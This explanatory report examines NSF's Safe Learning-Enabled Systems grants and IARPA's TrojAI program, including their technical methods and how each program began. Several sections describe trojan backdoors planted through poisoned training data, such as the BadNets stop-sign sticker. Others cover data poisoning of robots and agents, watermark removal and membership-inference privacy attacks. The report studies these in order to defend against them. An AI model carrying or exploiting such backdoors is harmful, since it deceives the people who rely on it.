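Distributional reinforcement learning, the basis of the Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State project, estimates how likely each possible reward is. The designer can then aim for the best average over, say, the worst 5 percent of runs. For the cautious method, that average is still 8. For the riskier one, the worst five runs in 100 are one crash and four ordinary runs, which average −10, so the cautious method is better by this measure. The weakness is that a system has to learn how likely crashes are from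 data that may contain hardly any.

The University of Pennsylvania's reinforcement-learning project has "conformal" in its title, which refers to a way of turning past errors into a safety margin. Suppose a robot has estimated its distance from an obstacle 99 times, and engineers have measured how far off each estimate was. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number k:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

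Here n is the number of past cases and α is the acceptable error rate. With 99 cases and an error rate of 5 percent, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 40 centimeters, the next estimate will be within 40 centimeters of the truth at least 95 percent of the time. This holds for any camera model, even if no one understands how it works.

The guarantee holds only if the new case comes from the same source as the old ones. If engineers recorded the 99 errors in daylight, it does not apply at night. Researchers also need guarantees for whole sequences of decisions, because a robot makes many in a minute. If a robot makes 20 estimates with independent errors, and each has a 95 percent chance of being within the margin, all 20 will be within it only 36 percent of the time.

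### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

The Wisconsin project addresses how models behave when conditions change. For example, a sign classifier has to assign every picture to one of its classes, and it can do so with high confidence even when the picture shows something it has never learned to recognize.

Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. For two classes with scores a and b, the probability of the first class is:

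eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With scores of 5 for "stop" and 0 for "speed limit", this gives 99.3 percent for "stop". Scores of −5 and −10 also give 99.3 percent, because only the difference between them matters. The second pair might come from a picture of a mailbox, which matches neither class well. You can see the poor match in the raw scores but not in the probability.

One standard detector therefore uses the overall level of the scores, the natural logarithm of eᵃ + eᵇ. This is about 5 for the first picture and −5 for the second, so a cutoff at 0 accepts the first and flags the second. With real data, an unfamiliar picture may share enough features with a known class to get high scores, and a strict cutoff will reject some ordinary pictures. The Wisconsin researchers set out to design new algorithms for detecting unfamiliar data in changing environments.

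Such a detector might not help with a trojan. A photo of a stop sign with a yellow square on it looks much like other photos of stop signs, and a trojaned model is trained to respond to the square with high confidence.

### Rules for generated text

Researchers at UCLA and Illinois study AI that generates output in sequence, such as a chatbot that writes one token at a time. The simplest way to enforce a rule is to block forbidden tokens. If a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a rule forbids the first, software can set the first word's probability to zero and rescale the others to 0.6 and 0.4, so the forbidden word never appears. But a harmful instruction can consist entirely of harmless words, so a useful rule has to concern the meaning of the whole text, which is much harder to define mathematically than a list of words.

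At the investigators' meeting in February 2025, Hanlin Zhang of Harvard gave a talk called "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". A watermark is a hidden pattern that developers add to AI-generated text or images so that software can recognize them. A strong watermark would be impossible to remove without lowering the quality of the text or image. An impossibility result can be as useful as a new safeguard, because it can keep developers and regulators from relying on a protection that can't work in general.

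### Why so many robots?

The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which came out of that meeting, states that most SLES investigators come from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (machines and infrastructure controlled by computers). Researchers in these fields have long worked with precise definitions of safety. For example, engineers can determine whether a robot hit a wall and measure how close it came.

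The workshop's participants found safety less well defined and more dependent on context for chatbots and medical recommendations. This put generative AI researchers at a disadvantage in a competition that required a precise safety claim. The Synergy grants required experiments on a real system, which may also have favored robotics laboratories, since they already had machines to test. NSF keeps its peer reviews confidential, so it isn't clear whether reviewers rejected interpretability proposals or received very few.

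The short summaries may also leave out some work on model internals. However, the full abstract of the Nebraska and Augusta project is consistent with its summary. It covers verification and testing in detail and contains nothing about reverse-engineering what a network has learned.

### The second round

No list of awards or total has been found for the January 2024 deadline, but the agenda of the investigators' meeting gives a partial picture. The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks by SLES investigators. Twelve match first-round projects in speaker and subject. The other nine probably come from the second round, and separate award information supports this for three.

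The count of nine matches the number of awards NSF had planned for the year, but the agenda may be incomplete. Princeton's first-round project, for example, had no talk. A University of Delaware project on self-driving cars may be another missing award. *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, by Peng, Shi and Yang, describes failures that start in the learned model, the hardware or an operating system that delivers decisions too late. Peng presented a poster at the meeting but wasn't among the 21 speakers.

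Six of the nine talks concern machines or software agents that act and make decisions, much like the first-round projects:

- Cornell and Georgia Tech study control systems that combine two kinds of learning.
- Purdue tests self-driving vehicles in near-collisions.
- The University of New Hampshire teaches robots to help older people at home by showing them what to do.
- The University of Utah works on guarantees for systems that learn rewards and behavior under uncertainty.
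- The University of Southern California studies the safety of several agents acting together.
- Oregon State tries to align an agent's norms with those of people.

One of the other three comes from Ohio State and covers the long-term safety of people and AI systems that influence each other. The remaining two come from different teams at Illinois.

The Cornell and Georgia Tech project combines model-based learning, in which a system uses a mathematical description of how it responds to each action, with model-free learning, in which it finds out by trial which actions work. Engineers can use the description to calculate a safe action in advance, but it may be wrong. Learning by trial doesn't require a description, though the trials can be dangerous. Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, propose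 monitoring for unsafe behavior and using a learning method that settles within a time the designers choose beforehand. They plan to test both with robotic cars in a scaled-down city and with people in a virtual-reality driving simulator.

CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* lists the Purdue award. White-box testing means testing a program with access to its internal structure. For a self-driving car, that could mean examining the neurons in its neural networks, or only following how information passes from the camera software to the planner. The project might therefore study model internals, but its title and emphasis on multiple modules aren't enough to count it as doing so.

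### Fraud detection and the problem of adversaries

One of the Illinois teams received $800,000, the Foundation maximum, for NetSafe, a project on graph neural networks (Adams, 2024, *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*). A graph neural network learns from connected data, such as bank accounts linked by payments. It judges an account by combining information about that account and its neighbors, so an error in one place can affect the result in another.

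Suppose a bank's system averages the risk scores of the accounts that have paid a customer and raises an alarm if the average is above 0.5. Three payers with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give an average of 0.4, so there is no alarm. If a bookkeeping error records the last payment twice, the average becomes 0.525 and the system flags an honest customer. A real graph network learns how to combine information from each node's neighbors and does so over several layers, which makes such effects harder to foresee.

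Hanghang Tong, who leads the project with Jingrui He, gives duplicated entries as an example of the disturbances they study. In *NetSafe*, Tong and He (2025) define safety as keeping the model's performance largely the same despite such disturbances and despite changes in the data. They want the model to recognize hazards, withstand them and report a justified level of confidence.

Tong's other example is fraudsters who change their behavior to get past the detector. NetSafe treats this as a change in the data, but the fraudsters are adversaries in the ordinary sense, as is anyone who tries to remove a watermark. NSF's exclusion of adversaries worked well enough for sorting proposals but is much harder to apply to real systems. A method that copes with changing data may also cope with some fraudsters, but its designers can't assume so, because a fraudster can look for the change that the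 method handles worst.

### Locating a task in a model's weights

The other Illinois team has done the SLES work closest to NSF's request for methods that inspect and change a model's internal logic. In *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching*, Zhao (2025) asks which of a model's weights hold what it learned for a particular task and whether researchers can move that knowledge into another model.

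Developers often fine-tune a general model for one task. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a list of changes called a task vector:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

θ stands for all the weights in a model. If three of them were 0.50, −0.20 and 0.80 before fine-tuning and 0.80, −0.21 and 0.82 afterward, the task vector is (0.30, −0.01, 0.02). The first weight changed most, but a small change in another weight can still matter if the model is sensitive to it.

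Adding several task vectors to the original model can produce one model that does several tasks. In the version Zhao describes, each vector gets a share α, and the shares add up to 1:

θ(merged) = θ(original) + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …

When two tasks have equal shares, the merged model gets only half of each task's change. The two tasks may also require opposite changes to the same weight.

Zhao and colleagues therefore look for a small part of each task vector that is enough for its task. They use a mask γ, with a 1 for every change to keep and a 0 for every change to discard, and choose it as follows:

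Minimize, over γ: L(θ(original) + γ·τ)

L is the model's error on the task, and the dot means multiplying each change by its own 1 or 0. In the example above, the mask (1, 0, 0) keeps the change of 0.30 and restores the other two weights to their original values. The team then stitches the selected parts from several models into one model. Where the parts don't overlap, each task can keep its full change.

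The researchers tested this on 12 language tasks using RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights. Each mask kept about 1 to 10 percent of the weights. They found that the selected weights were concentrated in the model's LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the network's activations.

The concentration is relative to each component's size. RoBERTa-base has only about 38,000 LayerNorm parameters, while a mask that keeps 1 percent of the model selects about 1.25 million weights. Even if the mask included every LayerNorm parameter, they would make up only a few percent of the selected weights, so most of the selected changes must be elsewhere. The finding suggests that LayerNorm parameters matter out of proportion to their number.

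Zhao also gives a theoretical limit on how much a task can suffer when developers merge whole task vectors:

Error of the merged model − error of the fine-tuned model ≤ 2·L·C·(1 + ε)

In this formula, L measures how sharply the error can rise as the weights move away from their fine-tuned values, and C limits the squared length of the task vectors. The last term, ε, measures how far the vectors are from being at right angles to one another, which is roughly how much the tasks interfere. If L is 2, C is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, merging can raise the error by at most 0.044. The limit is useful only if fine-tuning has changed the model only a little, because if C were 1, the limit would be 4.4, which is too large to rule out a serious loss of accuracy.

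The experiments show that a small set of changes can be enough for a task. They don't show that the set is the only one that works, or how the selected weights produce the answer. Zhao lists greater transparency as a possible benefit of the method but puts a question mark after it. The method also requires examples of the task to measure the error. A researcher could use it to look for the weights behind a known unwanted behavior, but would have no examples of a behavior that nobody knows about. TrojAI's evaluators had the same problem with their linear probes.

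### How strong the guarantees can be

Participants in the February 2025 workshop discussed what kinds of evidence researchers can now provide for a learned system. Formal verification gives the strongest kind, a proof that covers every input within stated limits. One technique works out a range of possible values for each neuron. If a neuron computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. The software repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for the network's final output. If every value in that range is safe, the network is safe for every input within the stated limits.

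However, the ranges are often wider than they need to be. If a later neuron receives the same number along two paths and subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0. Software that doesn't track that the copies are equal subtracts one range from the other and gets a range from −0.6 to 0.6. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the final range is too wide to prove anything. More precise techniques track how values are related but need far more computation, which is one reason why verification works on small networks and not yet on large language models.

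Statistical tests work on larger systems but can miss rare failures. If a car's software fails in one run out of 10,000, there is about a 90 percent chance that 1,000 random simulations will all miss the failure. Monitoring a system in use doesn't require predicting every situation in advance, but the monitor often has no correct answer to check the system against. If fog hides a pedestrian from the car's camera, a monitor that uses the same camera image may miss the pedestrian too.

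The participants also worried that designers who overestimate the worst case could make a system so cautious that it is less safe. For instance, a car that brakes hard at every shadow in case it is a pedestrian may be hit by the car behind.

### Attacks return to the agenda

The workshop's organizers had invited researchers from machine-learning theory and language processing to broaden the program's perspective. NSF's rules had excluded research on attackers from the grants, but one of the workshop's four discussion groups focused on it. This group thought data poisoning in robots and AI agents was among the topics that deserved more study, including cases where a robot does something harmful when it receives a special signal.

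That is a trojan, and two months earlier TrojAI's research teams had finished almost five years of work on the subject. None of the 16 references in the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* has TrojAI in its title. This suggests that researchers in the two programs had little contact, though the list is short and some participants may well have known the program. The groups could have used each other's results. SLES researchers had studied how to monitor robots for unsafe actions, while TrojAI's evaluators had planted triggers in simulated agents and measured how well detectors found them.

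The participants thought that a model that makes a correct prediction for the wrong reason should count as unsafe. Ordinary tests can't check for this. A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass they stand on would be unsafe by this definition, even with a perfect test score. Finding the flaw requires examining how the model reaches its answers or deliberately testing it on a picture of a cow on a beach.

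Interpretability had supporters at the workshop, but the attack group thought the methods needed to mature. Some studies used only toy examples, and findings from one model or task might not apply to another. Analyzing a model's internals still required deep expertise, so the group asked whether doctors or engineers could learn to use such tools on the models they rely on. It also pointed out that knowing which internal parts control a behavior could help attackers as well as defenders.

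### Results still to come

The workshop report sets out a research agenda. It doesn't assess the SLES projects one by one or compare their results with NSF's definition of success.

Many of the grants are still running. The Cornell and Georgia Tech award and the Purdue award both run through September 2027. FindGrants lists the Nebraska and Augusta abstract under a 2026 award number, with funding of up to $400,000 and an end date of July 2027. The listing gives no reason for the new number, but an investigator may have moved to another university and taken the grant along. Announcements and meeting agendas don't record cancellations, so they don't show whether NSF ended any SLES grants early in 2025 or 2026.

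Researchers must send annual reports to NSF, which shares them with the two philanthropic funders. Researchers must also submit a final report and a summary of the results for the general public within 120 days of the grant's end. For the awards that end in September 2027, both are due by late January 2028.

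## Did TrojAI come from a federal strategy plan or from IARPA itself?

TrojAI most likely came from IARPA itself. To justify the program, its sponsors cited recent academic papers and the risk of relying on models and data made by others, but they cited no strategy plan. A 2016 White House plan had called, in very general terms, for research on attacks of this kind. But IARPA's director had co-chaired the task force that wrote it, so the plan may have recorded a concern that people at IARPA already had.

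### Four tests of a plan's influence

A program can follow a plan, and match it, even if the plan had nothing to do with it. Four questions help to tell whether a plan caused a program:

- Did the plan come first?
- Did the agency cite the plan in the document that launched the program?
- Did the plan bring the agency money or an instruction?
- Do the people who ran the program credit the plan?

When a plan's goals are broad, the fact that it came before a program is weak evidence that it led to the program. If a plan calls for research on AI security, any agency that works on AI security will match it, whatever its reasons. The timing would be stronger evidence if a plan called for software that finds hidden triggers in finished models and an agency started such a program two years later, because coincidence would be unlikely.

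A broad match between a program and a plan's goals is weak evidence that the plan caused the program. In a made-up example, the chance that it did is 50 percent before anyone compares the two. If every program the plan caused would fit its goals, and 90 percent of other AI programs would too, a match raises the chance only to about 53 percent. A missing citation could be stronger evidence, in this case against a link. If agencies cite the plan in 60 percent of the announcements it inspired and 10 percent of the rest, an announcement without a citation lowers the chance from 50 to about 31 percent.

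### What the 2016 plan asked for

The National Science and Technology Council coordinates science policy across the federal government. In *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), it set seven priorities for federally funded AI research: long-term investment, collaboration between people and AI, ethics and law, safety and security, shared data sets, standards and benchmarks, and the workforce. TrojAI fits at least three of these: it was about security, NIST published its models for other researchers to use, and its leaderboard was a benchmark. But almost any AI research program would fit at least one of the seven, so the overlap is weak evidence that TrojAI came from the plan.

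The closest passage to TrojAI is in the plan's Strategy 4, on safety and security. The task force named "adversarial machine learning" as a key research area and described it as the study of how far AI systems can be compromised. Its examples were "contaminating" the training data, modifying algorithms, and making subtle changes to an object, such as adding a prosthetic that fools a facial recognition system. Contaminating training data was also the standard way to plant a trojan in TrojAI's early rounds. But the passage is a single sentence about how attackers can compromise a system. In it, the task force did not ask for a way to inspect a finished model of unknown history, which was TrojAI's original task.

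Attackers were a small part of Strategy 4. It starts with four reasons, none involving an attacker, why AI systems are hard to make safe and secure: complex environments, behavior that emerges as a system learns, badly specified goals, and the effects of human users.

In Strategy 4, the task force also wanted systems "intrinsically capable of explaining the reasons for their results to users," and gave the example of a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis. TrojAI's rules excluded methods that relied on a person to read an explanation, which would have been an odd choice if IARPA had designed the program to carry out Strategy 4.

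The plan did not provide money or give agencies orders either. According to the task force, it did not "define specific research agendas for individual Federal agencies". Agencies could pursue priorities that suited their own missions and budgets. The plan's two formal recommendations were to develop a framework for coordinating AI research and to study the AI workforce.

### From the first papers to the program

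| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | The White House releases the first strategic plan |
| August 2017 | University researchers publish an early trojan attack on neural networks |
| December 7, 2018 | IARPA posts a draft announcement for TrojAI |
| December 11, 2018 | IARPA posts an announcement for SAILS, a sister program on privacy |
| February 11, 2019 | President Trump signs an executive order on AI |
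| February 26, 2019 | IARPA holds a joint information day for applicants to both programs |
| May 2, 2019 | The Army Research Office and IARPA issue the final TrojAI announcement |
| June 21, 2019 | The White House releases an updated strategic plan |
| 2020 | TrojAI starts |

The 2017 paper was *BadNets*, by three researchers at New York University. They trained a network to misread a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign, and presented the attack as a weakness in the supply chain for machine learning models. TrojAI's standard example and reasoning are almost the same, although the final announcement doesn't list *BadNets* among its references. The draft came 16 months after *BadNets* and nearly 26 months after the plan.

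Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA* (2018) reproduces IARPA's summary of the draft announcement, which already includes the sticky note example in nearly the same wording as the final version. FedScoop's *Intelligence agency wants software to thwart AI trojan attacks* quotes more of the draft, including IARPA's argument that today's "vast, crowdsourced datasets" are impractical to clean or monitor. Neither the summary nor the quoted passages refer to a strategy plan. The full draft could still refer to one, but if so, IARPA left the reference out of both its summary and the final technical case.

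IARPA asked for comments on the draft by January 4, 2019. By May the Army Research Office had joined as co-sponsor, but the aim hadn't changed.

The executive order of February 2019 came closest to an instruction, because its first directive was for federal agencies to prioritize AI research in their yearly budgets. It may have made TrojAI easier to fund, but it can't have been the source of the idea, since IARPA had posted the draft two months earlier. IARPA had also announced the information day on January 25, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA announces Proposers’ Day for SAILS, TrojAI* (2019).

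The administration was already promoting AI research before the draft, for example in a July 2018 memo on research budgets. General enthusiasm for AI could explain why IARPA had money for a new AI program, but not why it chose to study trojans.

### SAILS, the sister program

SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) had the solicitation number just before TrojAI's, and IARPA posted the two announcements four days apart. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program* (2018) describes a program to protect the data used to train a model, planned for November 2019 to December 2021. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019) reported that the announcement was still a draft in January 2019.

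IARPA was particularly interested in two privacy attacks. In model inversion, an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct something about its training data, such as a recognizable feature of a person's face. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a person's data was in the training set. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease. If the model is far more confident about one person's record than about similar records it wasn't trained on, that person was probably in the training set and so has the disease.

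IARPA justified SAILS in the same way as TrojAI. It pointed to recent work showing that such attacks succeed and to the growing number of institutions that train models on sensitive data. The published summary cites no strategy plan.

### What the final announcement argued from

The U.S. Army Research Office listed eight papers with full dates in the technical part of the final announcement. Seven came out in 2017 or 2018, after the first strategic plan, and all five from 2018 are about trojans. The latest went online on December 1, 2018, six days before IARPA posted the draft.

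The Army Research Office used these papers to explain why existing defenses fell short:

- Some methods look for unusual clusters in the training data, which the buyer of a finished model doesn't have.
- Another method checks whether a particular input contains a trigger, but somebody first has to come across an input that does.
- A third searches for small changes to an image that switch the model's answer. So far it had worked on triggers at fixed pixels, such as a square in the lower left corner. A sticky note on a real sign turns up at different places in the picture, at different angles and in different light.

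The rest of the argument was about supply chains. Buyers can't vouch for the training data or for everyone who has handled the model, so the remaining defense is to inspect the finished model.

The program's sponsors and testers have given the same reasons for it ever since. IARPA justifies TrojAI by pointing to intelligence agencies' growing use of AI and the risk that a system fails during a critical mission. Kiran Karra, a research engineer at Johns Hopkins APL, one of the testing organizations, said the AI supply chain "will probably always have holes".

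The Army Research Office cited a federal procurement rule and a statute on defense research as the legal basis for the announcement. These allow an agency to hold an open competition for basic research on any suitable subject. The announcement's technical case, references and instructions on forms, budgets and contracts don't cite a national AI strategy. This omission would mean less if agencies never cited such plans in their calls, but a citation would have taken one sentence in a document of about 60 pages.

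### TrojAI in the 2019 update

Federal officials eventually connected TrojAI with the strategic plan. The White House released *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan: 2019 Update* (2019) on June 21 (COSSA, *Administration Releases Updated Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Plan*, 2019). A box in Strategy 4 lists what agencies had done since 2016 to support the strategy. It includes SAILS and TrojAI as programs that IARPA had announced in December 2018, along with a third program from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's counterpart to IARPA.

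The update therefore can't have caused TrojAI. It came out seven weeks after the final announcement, when researchers had already submitted their first short proposals. Work on the update began in August 2018, so IARPA staff may have known about it while they were writing the draft announcement. But the council started by asking the public how to revise the 2016 plan, and it didn't issue that request until September.

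A program's inclusion in the box is also little evidence of why it began. The same list includes the Department of Transportation's guidance on automated vehicles and the Defense Department's commitment to lead in military AI ethics. Officials could list such efforts under Strategy 4 after they had begun, and the council didn't write that Strategy 4 had led to any of the listed efforts.

The influence may even have run from the programs to the plan. The council's update separates attacks by effect. Adversarial examples make a system act wrongly, data poisoning corrupts what it learns, and model inversion exposes private information. DARPA's program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, deals with systems that an attacker fools into acting wrongly, TrojAI with models whose learning has been corrupted, and SAILS with models that leak private data. The 2016 plan has no such division,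 and its passage on attacks doesn't mention model inversion. Either the council had the new programs in mind, or it and the agencies had picked up the same categories from the research literature.

### How IARPA programs begin

IARPA's program managers come up with its programs, and they have several ways to find out whether an idea is ready. IARPA (2017) opened an agency-wide call for "seedlings", or small exploratory projects, and kept it open until May 2018. A manager can also publish a request for information, as John Beieler did with IARPA's *Deep Learning* (2018) three days before the TrojAI draft appeared. There is no sign that either of these led to TrojAI, but they show that IARPA had its own ways of starting AI programs and didn't need a national plan to do so.

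Jeff Alstott was TrojAI's first program manager. SCAI's short biography, *Jeff Alstott* (2025), describes programs at IARPA that covered AI, biosecurity, methods of analysis, and forecasting in science and technology. Alstott also helped lead intelligence working groups on AI and belonged to a team that won an award for technology counterintelligence, which protects technology from foreign spies and saboteurs. Someone with that experience would naturally worry about a tampered model from an outside supplier. Alstott may also have influenced the scoring, since TrojAI first judged detectors by the log score, which forecasters use to grade predictions, though machine-learning researchers know it just as well.

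This evidence is circumstantial. Alstott doesn't seem to have said publicly where the idea for TrojAI came from, and direct testimony would be stronger evidence than a biography.

Jason Matheny was IARPA's director when the government wrote the 2016 plan, but he may have left the job by the time of the draft. C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019) reports that after leading IARPA he became an assistant director of national intelligence, then launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. The center dates from January 2019, according to Lohn's *Hacking AI* (2020). Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019) reports that Stacey Dixon was IARPA's director by April 2019, when she spoke publicly about the agency's plans to protect training data. TrojAI went ahead under Dixon,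 so it didn't depend on Matheny staying in charge.

Matheny said at an intelligence conference in September 2019 that many current AI techniques had been "built without intelligent adversaries in mind", and that less than 1 percent of AI research funding went to security. He compared this with ordinary computing, where companies were still paying to patch weaknesses that engineers had built into systems in the 1980s or earlier. He said developers should prepare for adversarial examples, trojans and model inversion, almost the same list of attacks as in the 2019 update.

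The 1 percent figure suggests how much one program could matter. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and 1 percent of that is $11 million, roughly what a typical IARPA program cost per year by Matheny's own earlier account. The comparison is rough because total spending had grown by 2019 and he may have been including private companies. But if he held the same view while he led IARPA, he had a reason to support a program like TrojAI whether or not it fit a national plan.

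He made these remarks nine months after the draft, though, so they show what he thought about AI security in 2019 but not that he proposed TrojAI or pressed Alstott to start it.

### The case for the plan

The best argument that TrojAI came from the plan is that some of the same people were behind both. Matheny co-chaired the 2016 task force with Lynne Parker of NSF. Its members included officials from DARPA, the National Security Agency and NIST, which later ran TrojAI's tests. The task force developed the plan, according to the letter the National Science and Technology Council sent out with it. The plan also drew on information from every federal agency that funded computing research. So if the plan and TrojAI address the same concern, IARPA may have brought that concern to the plan.

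This makes it harder to separate the plan from IARPA as the source of TrojAI. Matheny could have raised contaminated training data at the task force in 2016 and encouraged a program on it two years later. In that case, the plan and TrojAI would have a common cause, and TrojAI might well have started without the plan. However, nobody has said who wrote the plan's sentence about contaminated data, and research on poisoning training data was already well known by 2016.

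IARPA and DARPA announced their three AI security programs within about three months, and together the programs covered the three main kinds of attack with little overlap. That looks like coordination, which the 2016 plan had recommended. By 2019, the council had set up three groups to coordinate AI research across agencies, and these groups could have helped IARPA and DARPA divide up the field. But two managers could also have agreed on the division by phone, or the agencies could have arrived at it separately by reading the same papers.

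Officials have made stronger claims for the plan. The *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, describes the 2019 update as "guiding Federal research investments". The update may have guided later decisions, including whether to keep funding TrojAI, but it came too late to guide the decision to start it. NITRD also wrote that agencies invest in areas that fit their own missions, and looking for sabotage in AI systems is an obvious task for an intelligence research agency.

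The plan may also have made TrojAI easier to approve. A manager who wants money for a new program has to persuade other people, and a sentence in a White House document is useful support even if the idea came from somewhere else. Nothing in the public record confirms this or rules it out. The best evidence would be the case Alstott made for TrojAI inside IARPA before December 2018. The plan probably helped if he quoted Strategy 4, but it probably made little difference if he relied on *BadNets* and the papers that followed it, as the argument in the public announcement suggests he did.

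## Did the NSF program come from a strategy plan, from NSF or from philanthropy?

SLES most likely began outside the government. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, says it helped start the program, and Open Philanthropy agreed to pay part of the cost. NSF adapted the idea to the kinds of researchers it already supported, and it alone chose the winners. The White House's next AI research strategy came out 12 weeks after the call for proposals, too late to have prompted it.

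### A year of negotiation

An announcement on an online forum for AI safety researchers presented the call as the outcome of "a year of negotiation". Its writer, probably Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, thanked Open Philanthropy for funding part of it and described that support as "essential to creating this opportunity". Whoever the writer was, they seem to have had inside knowledge of the talks.

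In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) wrote that it had helped "initiate and advise" a $20 million NSF fund for AI safety. This is the most direct evidence that the idea came from outside NSF, but the center had an interest in claiming credit because it was asking supporters for donations. NSF named Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners in its call and didn't mention the center. If Hendrycks did write the forum announcement, then the announcement and the review are also barely independent evidence.

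The center and Open Philanthropy were also linked. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* grant page, it recommended $5.16 million for the center's general support in November 2022, three months before the call. No evidence links that money to the talks with NSF. Open Philanthropy was also approaching other established scientific bodies, and it recommended $309,441 to the National Academies for research on machine learning in safety-critical settings.

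NSF could easily have found the $5 million that Open Philanthropy contributed, so it is odd that anyone called the money essential. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* puts NSF's spending on AI research at nearly $800 million a year, and the contribution, spread over the program's two funding years, is about 0.3 percent of that. The contribution more likely mattered because an outside partner with money gave NSF's staff a reason to put this topic ahead of the many others competing for a program.

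If the talks took a year, they started around February 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, so public alarm about chatbots can't have prompted them.

### Whose words are in the call?

In 2021, Hendrycks and three other researchers published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a list of topics they wanted machine-learning researchers to work on. They began the abstract by saying that ML systems are growing quickly, gaining new abilities and entering high-stakes use. NSF began its call with AI systems that "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities, and are deployed in high-stakes settings". The three points appear in the same order and in almost the same words, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

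The rest of the overlap is looser, and by 2023 many safety researchers used these terms.

| In NSF's call | In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* |
|---|---|
| Robustness to "extreme events" | A section on robustness, including rare and extreme events |
| Monitoring for hazards and anomalies, including after deployment | A section on monitoring, including anomaly detection |
| Unjustified confidence about unfamiliar inputs | Under monitoring, models that report their confidence accurately |
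| "Competently achieving unintended objectives" | A section on alignment, including models that exploit a badly chosen measure of success |
| Reverse-engineering a model's internal logic | No section |
| Research on attackers excluded | Attacks and planted backdoors included |

The last two rows suggest that Hendrycks did not write the call alone. Posting on a forum as Dan H, he says he left interpretability out of the paper because he was skeptical of attempts to reverse-engineer how networks compute their answers. Open Philanthropy is a more likely source for the call's passage on interpretability, since it had asked for such research in its own 2021 call. NSF staff could also have added the passage, because NSF already funded some work of this kind.

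Hendrycks probably wouldn't have chosen to exclude attackers. His center helped run a trojan detection competition in 2023, and in a comment collected in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, he quotes his earlier view that systems monitoring AI for destructive behavior "need to be robust to adversaries". NSF had a separate program for security research, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, and probably didn't want to fund the same subject twice.

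NSF's rule against funding safety gains that come only from better ordinary performance is closer to his thinking. In another forum comment, Dan H argues that researchers who claim to advance safety in particular should demonstrate it by experiment, and he gives trojan defense as an example of work that doesn't make models better at coding. But NSF's rule is weaker, as a reader of the announcement pointed out. For example, a tool that shows how a chatbot plans its next steps could help safety teams catch dangerous plans and also help engineers build a more capable chatbot. NSF could fund the tool because its contribution to safety doesn't depend on better ordinary performance, but a funder worried about speeding up AI might turn it down.

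### NSF's own interest in safe machines

NSF had funded research on cyber-physical systems since the late 2000s. Its Formal Methods in the Field program brought together researchers who prove properties of software and people who build it. The term "learning-enabled" was familiar from Assured Autonomy, a DARPA program announced in 2017 that sought safety guarantees for machines that keep learning.

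The practical parts of the SLES call, such as the stated assumptions and the tests on real systems, belong to this engineering tradition. Three of NSF's computing divisions issued the call together. David Corman, one of the four program officers they listed, had helped run the cyber-physical systems program.

Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write in *Science of Safe AI*, their report on the workshop for SLES researchers, that the need for safe robots and control systems "was the catalyst" for SLES. They mention the philanthropic partners but credit neither the Center for AI Safety nor a strategy plan. Six NSF staff members took part in the workshop, including two of the program officers from the call, so NSF probably didn't find the explanation absurd. But the report came two years after the call, when NSF had already given most of the grants to researchers from these fields, and NSF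 hadn't put robots first among the areas of concern in its 2023 call.

Officials' statements from 2023 are less helpful. Potomac Officers Club's *NSF Pursuing AI-Based Safe Learning-Enabled Systems Research* quotes Michael Littman, who headed one of the three divisions, on receiving "what appear to be some really fantastic proposals". Littman described the goal as completely safe software, with algorithms that improve as they take in more data. He clearly supported the program but didn't explain who had suggested it.

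It was normal for NSF to share a program's costs with companies and foundations, so outside money for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems does not show that the idea came from outside NSF. In 2019, NSF and Amazon started a joint program on fairness in AI, with each committing $10 million. The partners in NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* call, also from 2023, included Capital One, Intel and the Simons Foundation.

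NSF already funded work on AI robustness, safety and interpretability, but gave it only a small share of its AI money. This makes it less likely that SLES would have appeared without outside prompting. The Federation of American Scientists classified a sample of grants from NSF's computing directorate for 2018 to 2022 and found that about 6 percent of the AI money went mainly to robustness and safety, and about 2 percent to interpretability.

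### The strategy plan and two statutes

The 2023 update of the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan came out too late to have prompted the SLES call. NSF posted the call on February 27, 2023, and the White House released the update on May 23, three days before the first proposals were due. Officials may have discussed drafts of the update while NSF was preparing the call.

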